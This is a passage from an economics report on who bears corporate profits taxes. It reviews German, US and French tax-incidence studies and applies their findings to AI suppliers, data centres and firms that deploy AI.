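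Firms may respond differently to tax increases and cuts. Winter, Doerrenberg and colleagues (2025) asked German firms what they would do after randomly chosen, hypothetical changes in profit taxes. Firms said they would meet increases mainly with higher prices and smaller payouts to owners, whereas workers and investment would gain more from cuts. In their answers, larger changes put more of the burden on workers. Managers' predictions are weaker evidence than actual prices, but they suggest that studies that pool increases and cuts may understate how much an increase would raise prices.

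### From groceries to AI services

Price effects are likely to be smaller for AI mainly because American companies can now deduct chips, servers and most research immediately. In Dedola and colleagues' formula, the price response then shrinks towards the share of costs that companies still deduct slowly or not at all. For the earlier cloud provider with a $100m data centre, a higher tax rate would make only the building more expensive to finance. To break even after tax, the provider has to charge customers about $30.5m a year at a 21% rate and $30.7m at 28%, a rise of 0.6%. If Congress also made it deduct the equipment over five years, it would have to charge $32.0m, or 5% more than now. Providers would probably pass a rise of that size on to AI developers, who would pass it on to their customers, since every provider would face it.

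A national tax rise might raise prices more than a local one because it also applies to a firm's domestic rivals. In most of the German municipalities Dedola and colleagues studied, the tax change affected only one producer in their data. Its rivals elsewhere paid no more tax, which limited how far it could raise its price. A higher US federal rate would apply to all profitable American companies at once.

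An American profits tax wouldn't reach every AI supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic owe little or no profits tax while they have losses to deduct, and developers in other countries don't pay the American tax on their sales abroad. A profitable American supplier that raised its prices could lose customers to these competitors. Where chips or computing capacity are scarce, suppliers already charge what customers will pay, and a tax on their profit doesn't make customers willing to pay more.

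The effect would also be harder to measure than it is for groceries. A packet of soap changes little from year to year, but AI models improve and their prices fall quickly, so if firms passed the tax on to customers, it might appear only as a slower fall in prices.

A tax on AI profits will affect many people only through the companies that use AI. The insurer in the earlier example gained $5m from reorganising its claims department before its rivals caught up and premiums fell. If it deducts the cost at once, a 28% tax takes $1.4m of that gain. The project is still worth doing, so its rivals have the same reason to follow, and customers get the same lower premiums as they would without the tax. A tax on tokens would raise costs for both the insurer and its rivals, and in a competitive market they would pass much of that cost on through premiums.

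## What do local tax changes show about workers, landowners and owners?

A company's owners, its workers and landowners bear whatever part of a profits tax the company can't recover from customers. Much of the evidence on how they share this burden comes from towns and states that set their own tax rates, including the German municipalities covered by the studies of groceries and petrol.

### Why economists study local taxes

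National governments seldom change their tax rates, and when they do they usually change the rules on deductions too. If wages then stagnate, it is hard to say whether the rate, the deductions or a recession was the cause. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because wage growth differs between them for many reasons.

Germany's local business tax avoids most of these problems. The federal government decides which firms owe the tax and how they calculate their profit. Each municipality chooses only a multiplier, which it applies to a federal basic rate of 3.5%, so a multiplier of 400% gives a tax rate of 14%. About a tenth of Germany's roughly 10,000 municipalities change their multiplier each year, almost always upwards. Councils usually announce the change in December and it takes effect on 1 January, which leaves firms little time to prepare.

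Economists can then compare towns that raised the tax with towns in the same state or commuting area that didn't. Suppose average pay rises by 10% over five years in the towns that raised it and by 11% in the others. The estimated effect of the tax is then to reduce pay growth by one percentage point. A recession or a change in interest rates affects all the towns, so it cancels out. This method, called an event study, also shows whether pay was growing at the same rate in both groups before the tax rose. If it wasn't, the tax may not be the cause. For example, a failing factory could reduce both a town's pay and its revenue, leading the council to raise the rate.

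### Companies that stay where they are

In *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2016) point out that the standard model of a small open economy, in which companies earn no excess profits and workers bear the tax, can't easily explain why California had one in nine American business establishments when it taxed profits at nearly 10% and neighbouring Nevada had no corporate tax. Their explanation is that many firms are more productive in one place than they would be anywhere else.

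Suppose companies A and B would each earn $100m a year in San Jose. In Reno, Nevada, A would earn $85m and B $89m. With a 10% tax in California, both keep $90m in San Jose and stay there. If California raises the tax to 12%, they would keep $88m by staying. A stays because it would earn less in Reno, and its owners lose $2m a year. B moves and earns $89m, so its owners lose only $1m, but San Jose has fewer jobs and an empty office.

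People also differ in how attached they are to a place. When companies like B leave, employers in San Jose need fewer workers and pay falls. Workers with the weakest ties then move away, which limits the fall in pay but reduces the demand for housing. Rents fall too, and homeowners can't avoid the loss by moving their houses elsewhere. How much of the burden each group bears therefore depends on how readily companies and workers move, and on how much the supply of housing shrinks when rents fall.

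### The evidence from American states

Suárez Serrato and Zidar tested the model on changes in state corporate tax rates and in the rules that divide a company's profit between the states where it operates. When a tax cut let businesses keep 1% more of their profit, the number of establishments in the area grew by 3–4% over ten years. They used this growth and the effects on population, wages and rents to estimate that owners bear about 40% of the tax, workers 30–35% and landowners 25–30%.

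In a comment on this estimate, Malgouyres, Mayer and Mazet-Sonilhac (2023) showed that the model left out an effect implied by its own assumptions. The companies that a tax cut attracts were close to choosing somewhere else, so on average they suit the place less well than the companies already there. After accounting for this, and using standard values for parameters that couldn't be estimated precisely from the data, Malgouyres and colleagues put the owners' share closer to 25% than 40%. They also found that the model treated the cost of capital inconsistently.

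In a reply, Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2023) accepted both points and corrected the model. The corrected version works as follows when a state lets companies keep 1% more of their profit:

- **Wages.** Companies want about 2.6% more workers at the old wage. Dividing this by 2.42, a measure of how strongly workers and employers respond to pay, gives a wage rise of 1.08%.
- **Housing.** Rents rise by 0.68%. Workers spend about 30% of their income on housing, so they gain 1.08 − 0.3 × 0.68, or 0.88%.
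- **Profits.** The lower tax raises after-tax profit by 1%, and cheaper capital adds 0.20%. Higher wages take away 0.24%, which leaves a gain of 0.96%.

Workers' 0.88, landowners' 0.68 and owners' 0.96 add up to 2.52, so the shares are 35% for workers, 27% for landowners and 38% for owners. These shares are very close to the original result, but the owners' true share could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 74%.

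Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2024) narrowed this range by finding other ways to estimate profits. In their model, profit is a fixed multiple of the wage bill, so if existing firms hire more people after a tax cut, their profits must have risen. Using Census data on those firms, they estimated that owners bear 62% of the tax. Their second method used the average productivity of firms in an area. The more profitable a tax cut makes a place, the more firms it attracts that are poorly suited to it, so a fall in average productivity indicates a rise in profits. This method put the owners' share at 52%, with a very wide margin of error. They now think owners bear about half of the tax, workers 25–40% and landowners 10–25%.

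### Wages in German towns

In *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?*, Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch (2018) studied pay directly, using social security records covering every employee at about 15,000 German workplaces from 1999 to 2008, and 6,802 changes in the local business tax. Pay in towns that raised the tax had been growing in line with pay elsewhere, but fell behind after the increase. Employers hardly ever cut wages, but they gave smaller rises, so after a few years their workers earned less than they otherwise would have.

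When a tax increase left companies with 1% less of their profit, wages ended up 0.39% lower. This can be a large amount compared with the extra tax, because many firms pay more in wages than they earn in profit. Suppose a firm has a taxable profit of €10m and a wage bill of €13m, and that both the firm and its workers pay tax at 20%. The town raises the profits tax to 20.8%, so the firm pays €80,000 more tax and keeps 79.2% of its profit instead of 80%, which is 1% less. Wages fall by 0.39%, or about €51,000, which leaves the workers about €41,000 worse off after income tax. The firm saves the same €51,000 and keeps about €40,000 of it after tax, so its owners lose about €40,000 rather than the full €80,000.

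By this kind of calculation, Fuest and colleagues found that workers bear 51% of the tax, with a margin of error from about 17% to 84%. The estimate barely changed when they compared towns within the same commuting area, but it fell to 29% when they ignored differences between the German states.

Low-skilled, young and female workers lost the most. Wages also fell more at profitable firms, and at firms that negotiate pay directly with a union instead of following an industry-wide agreement. Both results suggest that workers were sharing the firm's rent. At very large firms, foreign-owned firms and firms with sites in several municipalities, the effect on wages was close to zero.

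### What happens to land and buildings

Fuest and colleagues divided the tax between workers and firm owners only. Gstrein and colleagues added owners of homes and commercial property, using more than 17,000 changes in the same tax. They collected prices from online portals, newspapers and estate agents for over 31 million properties advertised between 2008 and 2019, of which about 2.5 million were commercial premises such as offices, shops and factories. These are asking prices, but for homes they closely follow the prices in official sales records. The estimates also allow for changes in the property tax, which councils often make at the same time.

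Four years after a one-point rise in the business tax, the results were:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Sale price of commercial property | −2% to −3% |
| Rent of commercial property | about −1% |
| Sale price and rent of homes | about −1% |
| Wages in manufacturing | −0.9% |

Profits after tax fell at once and then partly recovered as wages and property prices adjusted. In a separate analysis, land prices fell by up to 4%, more than building prices. This fits the idea that landowners bear more of the tax because land can't be moved, while investors can stop putting up buildings. In the policy brief *Rethinking Corporate Tax Incidence*, Gstrein, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) argue that the tax therefore distorts decisions less than expected. A company that chooses a high-tax town pays less for its site, which offsets some of the tax.

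Commercial rents may have fallen less than sale prices because tenants can deduct nearly all their rent, while buyers can't deduct the full cost of financing a purchase. Landlords are also slow to cut rents and may leave a building empty instead, so Gstrein and colleagues consider the sale prices more reliable.

### From percentages to shares

Commercial landowners suffered the largest percentage loss, but they earn much less in total than workers do, so the percentages alone don't show how much money each group lost. Gstrein and colleagues therefore weight each group's loss by its income, a method from Suárez Serrato and Zidar's 2024 paper. The table uses this method for losses four to five years after a tax rise that leaves companies with 1% less of their profit.

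| | Loss | Income, if workers earn 100 | Loss in money | Share of burden | Share without weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm owners | 1.11% | 134 | 1.49 | 58% | 24% |
| Commercial landowners | 2.14% | 24 | 0.51 | 20% | 47% |
| Residential landowners | 0.98% | 30 | 0.30 | 12% | 22% |
| Workers | 0.29% | 100 | 0.29 | 11% | 6% |

The income figures follow from the model and a few assumptions, such as households spending 30% of their income on housing. Weighting is appropriate because an incidence share is a share of a burden measured in money.

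It also accounts for most of the difference from an earlier version of the same research. In May, Gstrein, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) reported unweighted estimates in *Pricing in the Taxman* that owners bear 36%, commercial landowners 40%, residential landowners 15% and workers 9%. Their November estimates, also unweighted and averaged over all the years after a tax change, are 41%, 37%, 14% and 8%. The measured effects changed little, although the fall in commercial prices shrank from about 3% to about 2%.

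In the first two years after the tax change, owners bear 86% of the burden and commercial landowners bear under 2%. Averaged over the whole period after the change, the owners' share is 72%.

### Why workers' share fell from half to a tenth

Gstrein and colleagues found a slightly larger effect on wages than Fuest and colleagues did, yet gave workers a share of 11% instead of 51%. Three things explain the gap:

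- **Profits.** Fuest and colleagues assume full competition, so the owners lose only the extra tax minus what the firm saves on wages. Gstrein and colleagues assume that companies have some control over their prices and earn large profits, so the owners have more to lose. Wages fell by 0.59% in the case shown in the table. If workers and owners were the only groups and housing costs didn't change, workers would bear 28%.
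- **Cheaper housing.** Lower housing costs make up for half of the fall in wages, which reduces workers' share to 16%.
- **Landowners.** Including their losses makes the total burden larger, and workers' share of it falls to 11%.

When Gstrein and colleagues removed property from their model and strengthened competition between companies, workers' share of the tax burden went back to about half. So the two teams disagree more about how to count the effects than about what happened in German towns.

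Counting cheaper housing as a gain makes sense for workers who rent, but those who own their homes don't benefit when home values fall. The calculation counts their loss under residential landowners. If workers owned all the homes, they would bear about 23% of the tax in total.

Firm owners' share of the tax depends on how large their profits are. The estimate of 134 in profit for every 100 of pay assumes that a 1% price rise costs a company 2.5% of its sales. Trade studies usually find a loss of 4–5%, which implies stronger competition and lower profits. At 5%, the same calculation puts the owners' share at 41% and the workers' at 16%. The choice of comparison group matters about as much. When the researchers compared towns across a whole state instead of within a commuting area, firm owners again bore about 41%, commercial landowners 35%, residential landowners about 20% and workers only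 about 5%. Firm owners bear the largest share in each of these versions, but a range of 41–58% describes it better than 58% alone.

None of these shares includes customers. Both German studies assume a town is too small to affect the prices its residents pay, and Gstrein and colleagues leave out customers elsewhere because a local council has no reason to consider them. If companies raise prices as much as the studies of groceries and petrol suggest, the other groups' shares of the full burden are smaller.

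### Data centres and software

A data centre can't move once built, and it needs a site with a large power connection. Suppose such a site lets a cloud provider earn $10m a year more than any other site would. The provider can't deduct the price of land, because land doesn't wear out. At a 21% tax rate it keeps $7.9m a year, which is worth $99m to investors who require an 8% annual return. At 28% it keeps $7.2m, worth $90m. If several providers bid for the site, its seller receives about 9% less after the rate rises, and the buyer's shareholders lose nothing on the site. A provider that bought the site before the rise bears the loss itself. Bidders that owe no tax because of past losses, as some AI developers do, would help hold the price up.

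The result is different if the landowner leases the site, because the provider can deduct the rent. It would pay up to $10m a year in rent at either tax rate, so the landowner loses only if she owes corporate tax on that rent.

The German estimates can't show how large these effects would be, because the local business tax barely affects data centres. The law divides a company's profit between the municipalities where it has sites according to payroll. If a company earns €100m in Germany and 1% of its payroll is at a data centre, the data centre's town can tax only €1m of profit. A one-percentage-point rise in the tax rate costs the company €10,000 a year, which is too little to affect the price of the site. The estimates therefore mostly reflect businesses with many employees. Evidence from American states has a similar limitation where states divide profit according to where a company sells,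 because moving a data centre doesn't change the company's tax bill.

A national tax has neither limitation, because it applies to all the profit a company reports in the country. Landowners near power connections could then bear a noticeable part of the tax on data centres. Few people work in a running data centre, so the local wage effects that dominate the German research would probably be small.

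Software can run almost anywhere, but its owners may still find a local tax difficult to avoid because the people who write it are harder to move. An AI developer whose engineers want to stay in San Francisco is like company A, and its owners would bear most of a moderate state tax increase. The more a developer's profit depends on its code and the less on its location, the more it resembles company B.

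The tax changes had near-zero effects on wages at very large and foreign-owned firms, which is relevant because many AI suppliers are very large and operate in many countries. Fuest and colleagues attribute those results to the firms' greater ability to shift profit elsewhere. If that is right, workers at these firms bore little of the tax partly because the firms avoided it, and the owners did not necessarily bear more.

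### From a town to a country

In a summary for VoxEU, Fuest and colleagues give two reasons why a national tax might affect wages differently than a local one. Workers can move to another town more easily than to another country, so a national tax could reduce their pay more. But a national tax also changes other prices, such as those firms charge for their products and pay for supplies, which could leave less of the burden on wages.

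Workers bear 25–40% of the tax in estimates from American states and about 11% in estimates from German towns. Landowners bear 10–25% in the American estimates and about 32% in the German ones. Gstrein and colleagues think this is partly because Americans move less readily between states than Germans do between towns. Even fewer people would leave in response to a national tax, so housing costs might fall less, and workers might bear some of the share that falls on residential landowners in the German estimates.

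Link, Menkhoff and colleagues (2022) found in *Corporate Taxes Reduce Investment* that German firms invested less after municipalities raised the business tax. A higher American rate would reduce investment much less, because expensing lets firms deduct the cost of investment immediately. This helps workers, though their wages could still fall through rent sharing, in which firms share part of their profits with workers.

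The German councils' tax increases were also smaller, averaging about 0.8 points. A rise from 21% to 28% would be almost nine times as large. Companies that stay put after a small increase, like company A, might leave after one that large.

The comparison between towns also can't detect a loss that every town shares. Suppose a national tax rise lowers pay by 1% everywhere. Average pay would grow by 9% instead of 10% in some towns and by 10% instead of 11% in others, and the gap would still be one point. Suárez Serrato and Zidar's comparison between states has the same limitation, since their estimates leave out any effect of a state's tax on the whole country.

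## What did the 2017 US tax cut show, and does it hold for the whole economy?

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 cut the top federal rate on corporate profits from 35% to 21%, which Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected to cost $1.35tn over ten years. Economists normally have no comparison group for a national tax change, but this law treated two kinds of company differently, so they could compare the two.

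### Two kinds of company, two tax cuts

C corporations pay the corporate tax. An S corporation has no more than 100 shareholders, nearly all of them American individuals, and its profit is taxed as their personal income. The 2017 law cut the top rate on that income from 39.6% to 37%, or to 29.6% for owners who qualified for a new deduction. Both kinds of company operate in most industries, from construction to health care, and many are similar in size. So a C corporation usually got a bigger tax cut than the S corporations it competed with.

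Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers’ Earnings*, used that difference to measure the law's effects. They linked the tax returns of 49,235 firms from 2013 to 2019 to the wage records that employers file for each worker, then tracked how C corporations changed relative to S corporations of similar size in the same industry.

The method assumes that C and S corporations would have moved in parallel without the law, as they had in the years before it, and that both respond in the same way to the same tax change. To check the second assumption, Kennedy and colleagues reran an earlier study of faster deductions for equipment and found that investment by the two groups had responded to almost the same degree.

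The average C corporation gained less than the headline rates suggest, because many firms were making losses and owed no tax. Its tax on an extra dollar of profit fell by about 4 cents more than an S corporation's, so it kept 5.5% more of that dollar. These were the other changes at C corporations, relative to S corporations:

| | Change after the 2017 law |
|---|---|
| Stock of equipment and buildings | +4.6% |
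| Number of employees | +1.3% |
| Total payroll | +2.0% |
| Sales | +2.7% |
| Profit after tax | +9.1% |
| Dividends, at firms that paid them | +16.2% |
| Pay of the firm's median worker | No detectable change |
| Pay at the firm's 95th percentile | +1.2% |
| Pay of the five best-paid employees | +2.6% |

Average pay rose by 0.7%, and the increase went to the best-paid tenth of each firm's staff. Workers at the 95th percentile gained about $2,100 a year, and each firm's five best-paid employees, whom the study treats as executives, gained about $9,700 each. Executives' raises had little to do with how well their firms performed, since allowing for each firm's sales growth reduced them only from 2.6% to 2.0%.

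### Dividing the gains

To turn these percentages into shares of the gain, Kennedy and colleagues needed to know how much income each group started with. The table applies their method to a C corporation that divides $100 a year between pay and profit, and shows what happens when the firm can keep 1% more of each extra dollar of profit.

| | Income before | Increase | Gain | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
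| Owners | $16 | 1.06% | 17.0 cents | 60% |
| Executives | $8 | 0.47% | 2.3 cents | 8% |
| Other workers in the best-paid tenth | $44 | 0.26% | 8.2 cents | 32% |
| All other workers | $32 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The workers' gains are counted after income tax, at rates of 39.6% for executives and 28% for the other high-paid workers. Counting pay before income tax would lower the owners' share to about 53%. The published shares come from unrounded figures, so they differ slightly from shares calculated from the rounded cents.

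Many people are both workers and shareholders, so the researchers also divided the gains by household income. The top tenth of households received 87%. The other 90% received 13%, all of it as shareholders, because they hold about a fifth of the shares that Americans own. This calculation assigns all of the owners' gain to American households. Foreigners held about a third of the shares, so in a separate calculation about 20% of the gain went abroad.

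Kennedy and colleagues estimate that private incomes rose by about $1.47 for each dollar of revenue the government gave up in the 2017 tax cut, because the firms that received the cut also expanded. They regard this as an upper limit, since some of the expansion came at the expense of other firms.

### Which AI firms the sample resembles

The study covers firms with at least ten employees and annual sales between $1m and $10bn. It leaves out publicly listed companies, companies that make more than 5% of their sales abroad, and the few that changed legal form. The average firm had 472 employees and sales of $137m.

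These rules exclude NVIDIA, Microsoft, Alphabet and nearly every other large AI supplier. Anthropic would be excluded by its size alone, because its revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded the limit for a whole year. The sample is a better guide to firms that deploy AI, such as a private regional insurer or a chain of clinics that uses AI to process its paperwork.

No S corporation is large enough to serve as a comparison for NVIDIA, so any figure for the largest companies is an extrapolation. When Kennedy and colleagues extended their calculation to include large C corporations, owners and foreigners received a modestly larger share. They also report that their estimates of the investment response are close to those other researchers found with a different method and sample. This agreement makes the investment estimates somewhat more credible, but it is little evidence of how a large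 technology company divides its profit.

The main results also cover only the first two years after the law. After five years, C corporations still had more capital and higher profits than comparable S corporations, but the gap in payroll and pay had narrowed. The government's pandemic loans went disproportionately to S corporations and supported their payrolls, so the later figures can't show whether the workers' gains would have lasted without the loans.

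The 2017 law cut the tax rate and also raised the immediate deduction for equipment from half the cost to all of it. Both kinds of company received the larger deduction, so it largely cancels out of the comparison. But from 2002 to 2014, firms claimed immediate deductions on only 50–70% of the spending that qualified, and Kennedy and colleagues assume a rate of 60% both before and after the law. If a firm deducts 60% of its equipment at once and the rest over five years, the earlier formula gives a user cost of 8.1% at a 21% tax rate and 8.2% at 28%. So even with incomplete claims, a higher rate would still do little to discourage investment in equipment now.

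### A rise may not be a cut in reverse

If a rise from 21% to 28% reversed these effects, firms would keep 9% less of each extra dollar of profit, and owners' after-tax profit would fall by about 9%. Executives would earn about 4% less, or $16,000 a year. A worker at the 95th percentile would earn about 2% less, or $3,500, and the median worker's earnings would not change.

A tax rise may not simply reverse the effects of a tax cut. Employers seldom cut pay, so they may find it easier to hand out a bonus after a tax cut than to take it back after a rise. The managers in Winter and colleagues' German survey also expected workers to gain more from a cut than they would lose from a rise. If firms behave that way, the 40% of the gain that went to executives and other high-paid workers would overstate what employees lose when the rate goes up. The comparison of C and S corporations doesn't measure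 prices, so it can't show how much customers would pay.

By contrast, the study of German wages, which looked mostly at tax rises, found that low-skilled workers lost the most. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that rises and cuts may affect workers differently, or that the German result reflects small firms whose workers can't easily move. They also note that a tax increase on the owners of American S corporations fell mainly on those owners and their high-paid employees. The 2017 cut followed the same pattern, so the difference between Germany and the United States looks at least as important as the difference between rises and cuts.

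### What a comparison between firms can't show

Suppose C corporations and S corporations each employ 1,000 people in a city, and ten people leave S corporations for C corporations after the tax cut. C corporations now employ 1,010 people and S corporations 990. The comparison shows a 2% gain for C corporations relative to S corporations, but the city has no more jobs than before.

After the 2017 tax cut, new employees at C corporations were more likely than before to have come from S corporations, but no more likely to have come from outside the corporate sector or to have had no job. Unemployment was at a 17-year low, so there were few unemployed workers to hire. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the law probably added few jobs overall.

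The comparison can also miss a gain in pay that both kinds of company share. If extra hiring by C corporations pushes up the going rate for accountants, S corporations have to match it, and the pay gap between the two stays the same. The study's finding that most workers gained nothing therefore means only that their pay did not rise relative to pay at S corporations.

Kennedy and colleagues looked for a wider gain by comparing states, and industries within states, where C corporations made up different shares of total sales. Median pay grew no faster where that share was higher. But the margin of error allows for a rise of 0.21% in median pay for every 1% increase in the profit that firms kept. The law let firms in the study's size range keep about 11% more, so median pay could have risen by about 2.3%, or $1,100 a year, without the test detecting it. The test also could not detect any gain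 that all states shared.

The tax cut probably does raise pay across the economy, but by much less than its supporters promised. Before the vote, the White House Council of Economic Advisers predicted that the law would raise pay by $4,000 to $9,000 a year. Economists have since used the measured rise in corporate investment, which they estimate at 8% to 14%, to model the effect on the whole economy. They put the long-run gain at about $750 a year per worker, or 1% of average pay.

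Even a 1% raise matters for who bears the tax, because so many people receive it. If 150m workers each gained $750, they would receive about $112bn a year. The rate cut was expected to cost $135bn a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the $750 also includes the effect of full expensing and takes years to arrive. Still, a raise too small to detect by comparing firms could be worth nearly as much as the tax cut.

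### From 29% to 15%

*Micro vs. Macro Corporate Tax Incidence* (Margolin, 2024) measures how far an estimate based on individual firms can differ from one for the whole economy. It uses French tax and wage records for 2009–2019, when France raised and cut its corporate tax for different groups of firms.

Margolin builds on Harberger's model of a closed economy but makes every firm pay the tax. Its firms differ in how productive they are and how much they rely on machines. Workers prefer some employers to others, perhaps because of the location or the colleagues, so a firm that pays slightly less than its rivals loses only some of its staff. Margolin set the model's parameters to match how French firms responded to changes in their tax rates, then simulated a one-percentage-point cut in the tax rate.

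When the tax rate falls in the model, firms immediately want more machines, but savers can add to the country's stock only gradually. The price of renting a machine therefore jumps, and machine owners collect close to 60% of the gain at first. As more machines arrive, the rental price falls back and pay rises, because each worker has more equipment.

Workers therefore receive their gains later than anyone else, and a delayed gain is worth less. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent raise of $1,000 a year is worth $25,000 if it starts at once, but about $21,000 if it builds up evenly over ten years.

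| | Workers | Shareholders | Owners of machines and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, using the wage response of individual firms | 29% | 71% | – |
| Model of the whole economy | 15% | 61% | 24% |
| Same model, if all firms were alike | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Same model, if tax revenue goes to workers | −5% | 77% | 28% |

The standard formula treats the country as too small to affect the return on capital, so it leaves out the people who own the machines. Including them explains part of the fall in the workers' share from 29% to 15%. If only workers and shareholders are counted, with shares of 15% and 61%, the workers' share is 20%. The rest of the fall comes mainly from the slow rise in wages.

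Differences between firms have the opposite effect and raise workers' share, which would be only 5% if all firms were alike. Firms that rely heavily on machines raise pay the most after a tax cut. In France these firms also tend to be larger and to pay better, so many workers get the biggest raises.

In the last row, the government pays the tax revenue to workers. A tax cut then reduces those payments by more than it raises wages, so workers lose. The other rows leave out how the government uses the revenue, as most studies of incidence do.

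The direction of these adjustments deserves more weight than the exact shares. When a French firm kept 1% more of its profit, average pay rose by only 0.012%, compared with 0.39% in the German study. Margolin doesn't show how so small a response leads to a share of 29%. The closed-economy assumption also matters, because foreign investors can help pay for new machines in the United States. The rental price would therefore jump less and wages would rise sooner, which would push the workers' share back up.

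### Why machines make wages more sensitive to the tax

A company can deduct all of its wages but, in most tax systems, only part of the cost of its machines, so a higher profit tax rate makes machines more expensive relative to workers. This hardly matters at a consulting firm, where machines are a small part of total costs. At a steelworks, total costs rise a good deal, so the company produces less and needs fewer workers. It can then offer lower pay without running short of staff.

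Margolin derives a formula for this direct effect, before prices and wages elsewhere adjust. With the values estimated for France, the percentage change in a firm's pay when it keeps 1% more of its profit is:

```
change in pay = 0.915 × (1 − x) ÷ (0.715 + 0.915x) × (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − λτ)
```

As before, τ is the tax rate and λ is the value of the deductions. The wage share, x, is the fraction of the firm's output paid in wages, divided by 0.638, the highest that fraction can be in the model. The table gives the formula's results for two firms, one that pays out 60% of its output in wages and one that pays out 30%.

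| | 60% paid in wages | 30% paid in wages |
|---|---|---|
| France, 33.3% tax rate, λ = 0.68 | 0.014% | 0.175% |
| US data centre owner, 21% tax rate, λ = 0.87 | 0.006% | 0.069% |
| Full expensing of everything, λ = 1 | 0% | 0% |

Under French rules, pay at the machine-heavy firm responds about twelve times as strongly. The second row applies the French values to the earlier American data centre, which deducts its equipment at once and its building, a fifth of the cost, over 39 years. Its response is 40% of the French one. If the tax rate rose from 21% to 28%, pay at the machine-heavy firm would fall by about 0.6%. If buildings could also be deducted at once, the effect would disappear, because the tax would no longer raise the cost of machines relative to workers.

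The French data support the pattern more clearly for jobs than for pay. Among the fifth of firms that spent the smallest share of their output on wages, payroll grew by 0.67% when the firm kept 1% more of its profit. Payroll fell at the three-fifths of firms that relied most on labour, as workers moved to the firms that were expanding. Pay per worker also rose most at the machine-heavy firms, but the results for the other firms were uneven. In the US, payroll also responded more strongly in industries that use a lot of capital, but Kennedy and colleagues found no strong evidence that pay did.

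Swonder and Vergara, in *A Simple Model of Corporate Tax Incidence*, reach the same conclusion about machine-heavy firms with fewer assumptions. Their companies choose between investing at home and earning a fixed return abroad, and workers take a job only if the pay is worth it to them. In one simulation, a 30% tax reduces employment by 7.3% if production relies little on capital and by 33.3% if it relies heavily on it. Wages follow a similar pattern. These numbers are much too high for the United States today, because the model lets companies deduct none of their investment. The effect reverses if machines can easily replace workers, because a tax that discourages machines then protects jobs.

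### Data centres have many machines and few workers

Data centres are among the most machine-heavy businesses, so under the formula their employees' pay appears unusually exposed to a higher tax. But the effect on all workers depends on how many people those firms employ.

Suppose a tax cut raises pay by 0.01% at a labour-intensive firm with 100 employees and by 0.20% at a machine-heavy firm. If the machine-heavy firm employs 300 people, the average worker gains 0.15%. If it employs 10, the average worker gains 0.03%. A study that gives each firm equal weight would report 0.105% in both cases. French manufacturers and utilities are closer to the first case, and data centres are closer to the second. In France, differences between firms raise the workers' share, but they would probably do little to raise it for AI infrastructure.

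The slow adjustment in Margolin's model may be more relevant to AI. Chips, power connections and suitable sites are already scarce, and their suppliers can't increase output quickly. If data centre owners want less equipment, the prices of these scarce inputs are therefore likely to fall first, which would reduce the income of the chip designers and landowners who sell them. A higher tax rate with expensing would lower these prices only a little, because it barely changes how much equipment is worth buying. The proposals to end expensing for data centres would lower them more, and NVIDIA's shareholders would then bear part of the tax even though the data centre owners send it to the government.

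## Which workers and which shareholders carry the burden?

After the 2017 tax cut, the extra pay at C corporations went to executives and the best-paid tenth of staff. New equipment doesn't easily explain this, because most people who use it are in neither group. More likely, firms shared their rents with these employees. Under expensing, rent sharing is one of the few ways a higher tax rate can still reduce pay.

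### How rent reaches employees

Gale and Thorpe describe several ways that workers and executives can receive part of a firm's rent. A union can bargain for a share. Some firms choose to pay more when they earn more, without formal bargaining. Executives often have contracts that tie their pay to performance, and some use weak oversight to pay themselves more than shareholders would want.

Suppose the example firm earns $120m of rent and pays staff a bonus pool equal to a quarter of what that rent would be after tax. The government taxes only the rent, and the firm can deduct the bonuses.

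| | At 21% | At 28% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent before tax and bonuses | $120.0m | $120.0m | – |
| Bonus pool | $23.7m | $21.6m | −$2.1m |
| Tax on the rest | $20.2m | $27.6m | +$7.3m |
| Rent the owners keep | $76.1m | $70.8m | −$5.2m |

Staff bear 29% of the extra tax, although the firm's investment, output and prices are the same as before.

The result depends on the bonus formula. If the pool were a quarter of the rent before tax, it would be $30m at either rate and the owners would bear the whole increase. They also bear all of it in the simplest bargaining model, because the tax takes a fixed percentage of whatever they keep and so gives them no reason to settle for a different split. A higher rate even lowers the after-tax cost of a dollar of bonus to the owners, from 79 cents to 72.

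So workers who share a firm's rent bear a tax on it only if their pay follows profit after tax, as it does when a contract depends on the share price. Gale and Thorpe assume that pay does follow profit after tax. Studies of tax changes can test this assumption, but studies of patents or new customers can't, because those raise profit before tax.

### Which employees share it

Much of the American evidence comes from tax cuts. Dobridge and colleagues (2021), whose work Gale and Thorpe review, linked workers' pay records to company tax returns to study a deduction for domestic production. Ohrn (2022) studied how the same deduction and faster write-offs affected the pay of the top five executives at listed firms. Carbonnier and colleagues (2022) studied a French corporate tax credit, and Kline and colleagues (2019) studied firms that won valuable patents.

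A tax rise is closer to the case this report considers. In 2013 the top US personal income tax rate rose, which increased the tax many S corporation owners owed on their firms' profits. Risch (2024), in *Does Taxing Business Owners Affect Employees?*, compared employees of similar firms whose owners' taxes rose by different amounts. Employment didn't change, but pay grew more slowly where the owners' taxes rose more.

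| Study | What changed | Workers' part | Which workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobridge and colleagues | Tax deduction for US production | 80% of the gain | Half of it to the best-paid 1% in each firm |
| Carbonnier and colleagues | French tax credit | 50% of the gain | Almost all higher-skilled |
| Kline and colleagues | A valuable patent | About 30% of the gain | Mostly the top quarter, especially officers |
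| Ohrn | Two US tax breaks | 17–25% of the tax saved | Five executives only |
| Risch | 2013 tax rise on owners | 11–18% of the extra tax | Nearly all in the top 30% |

The studies agree much more on who shares than on how much. Part of the 80% may belong to owners, because at small firms more than half of the best-paid 1% own part of the business. In *The Distributional Effects of Firm Demand Changes*, Wang and Young (2025) used tax records that identify both the workers and the owners of S corporations, and found that counting owners' wages as workers' pay would overstate the workers' part of a gain by 40%. Risch's firms are small too, with a median of seven employees and one owner, so his 11–18% is a better guide to a local business that uses AI than to Microsoft.

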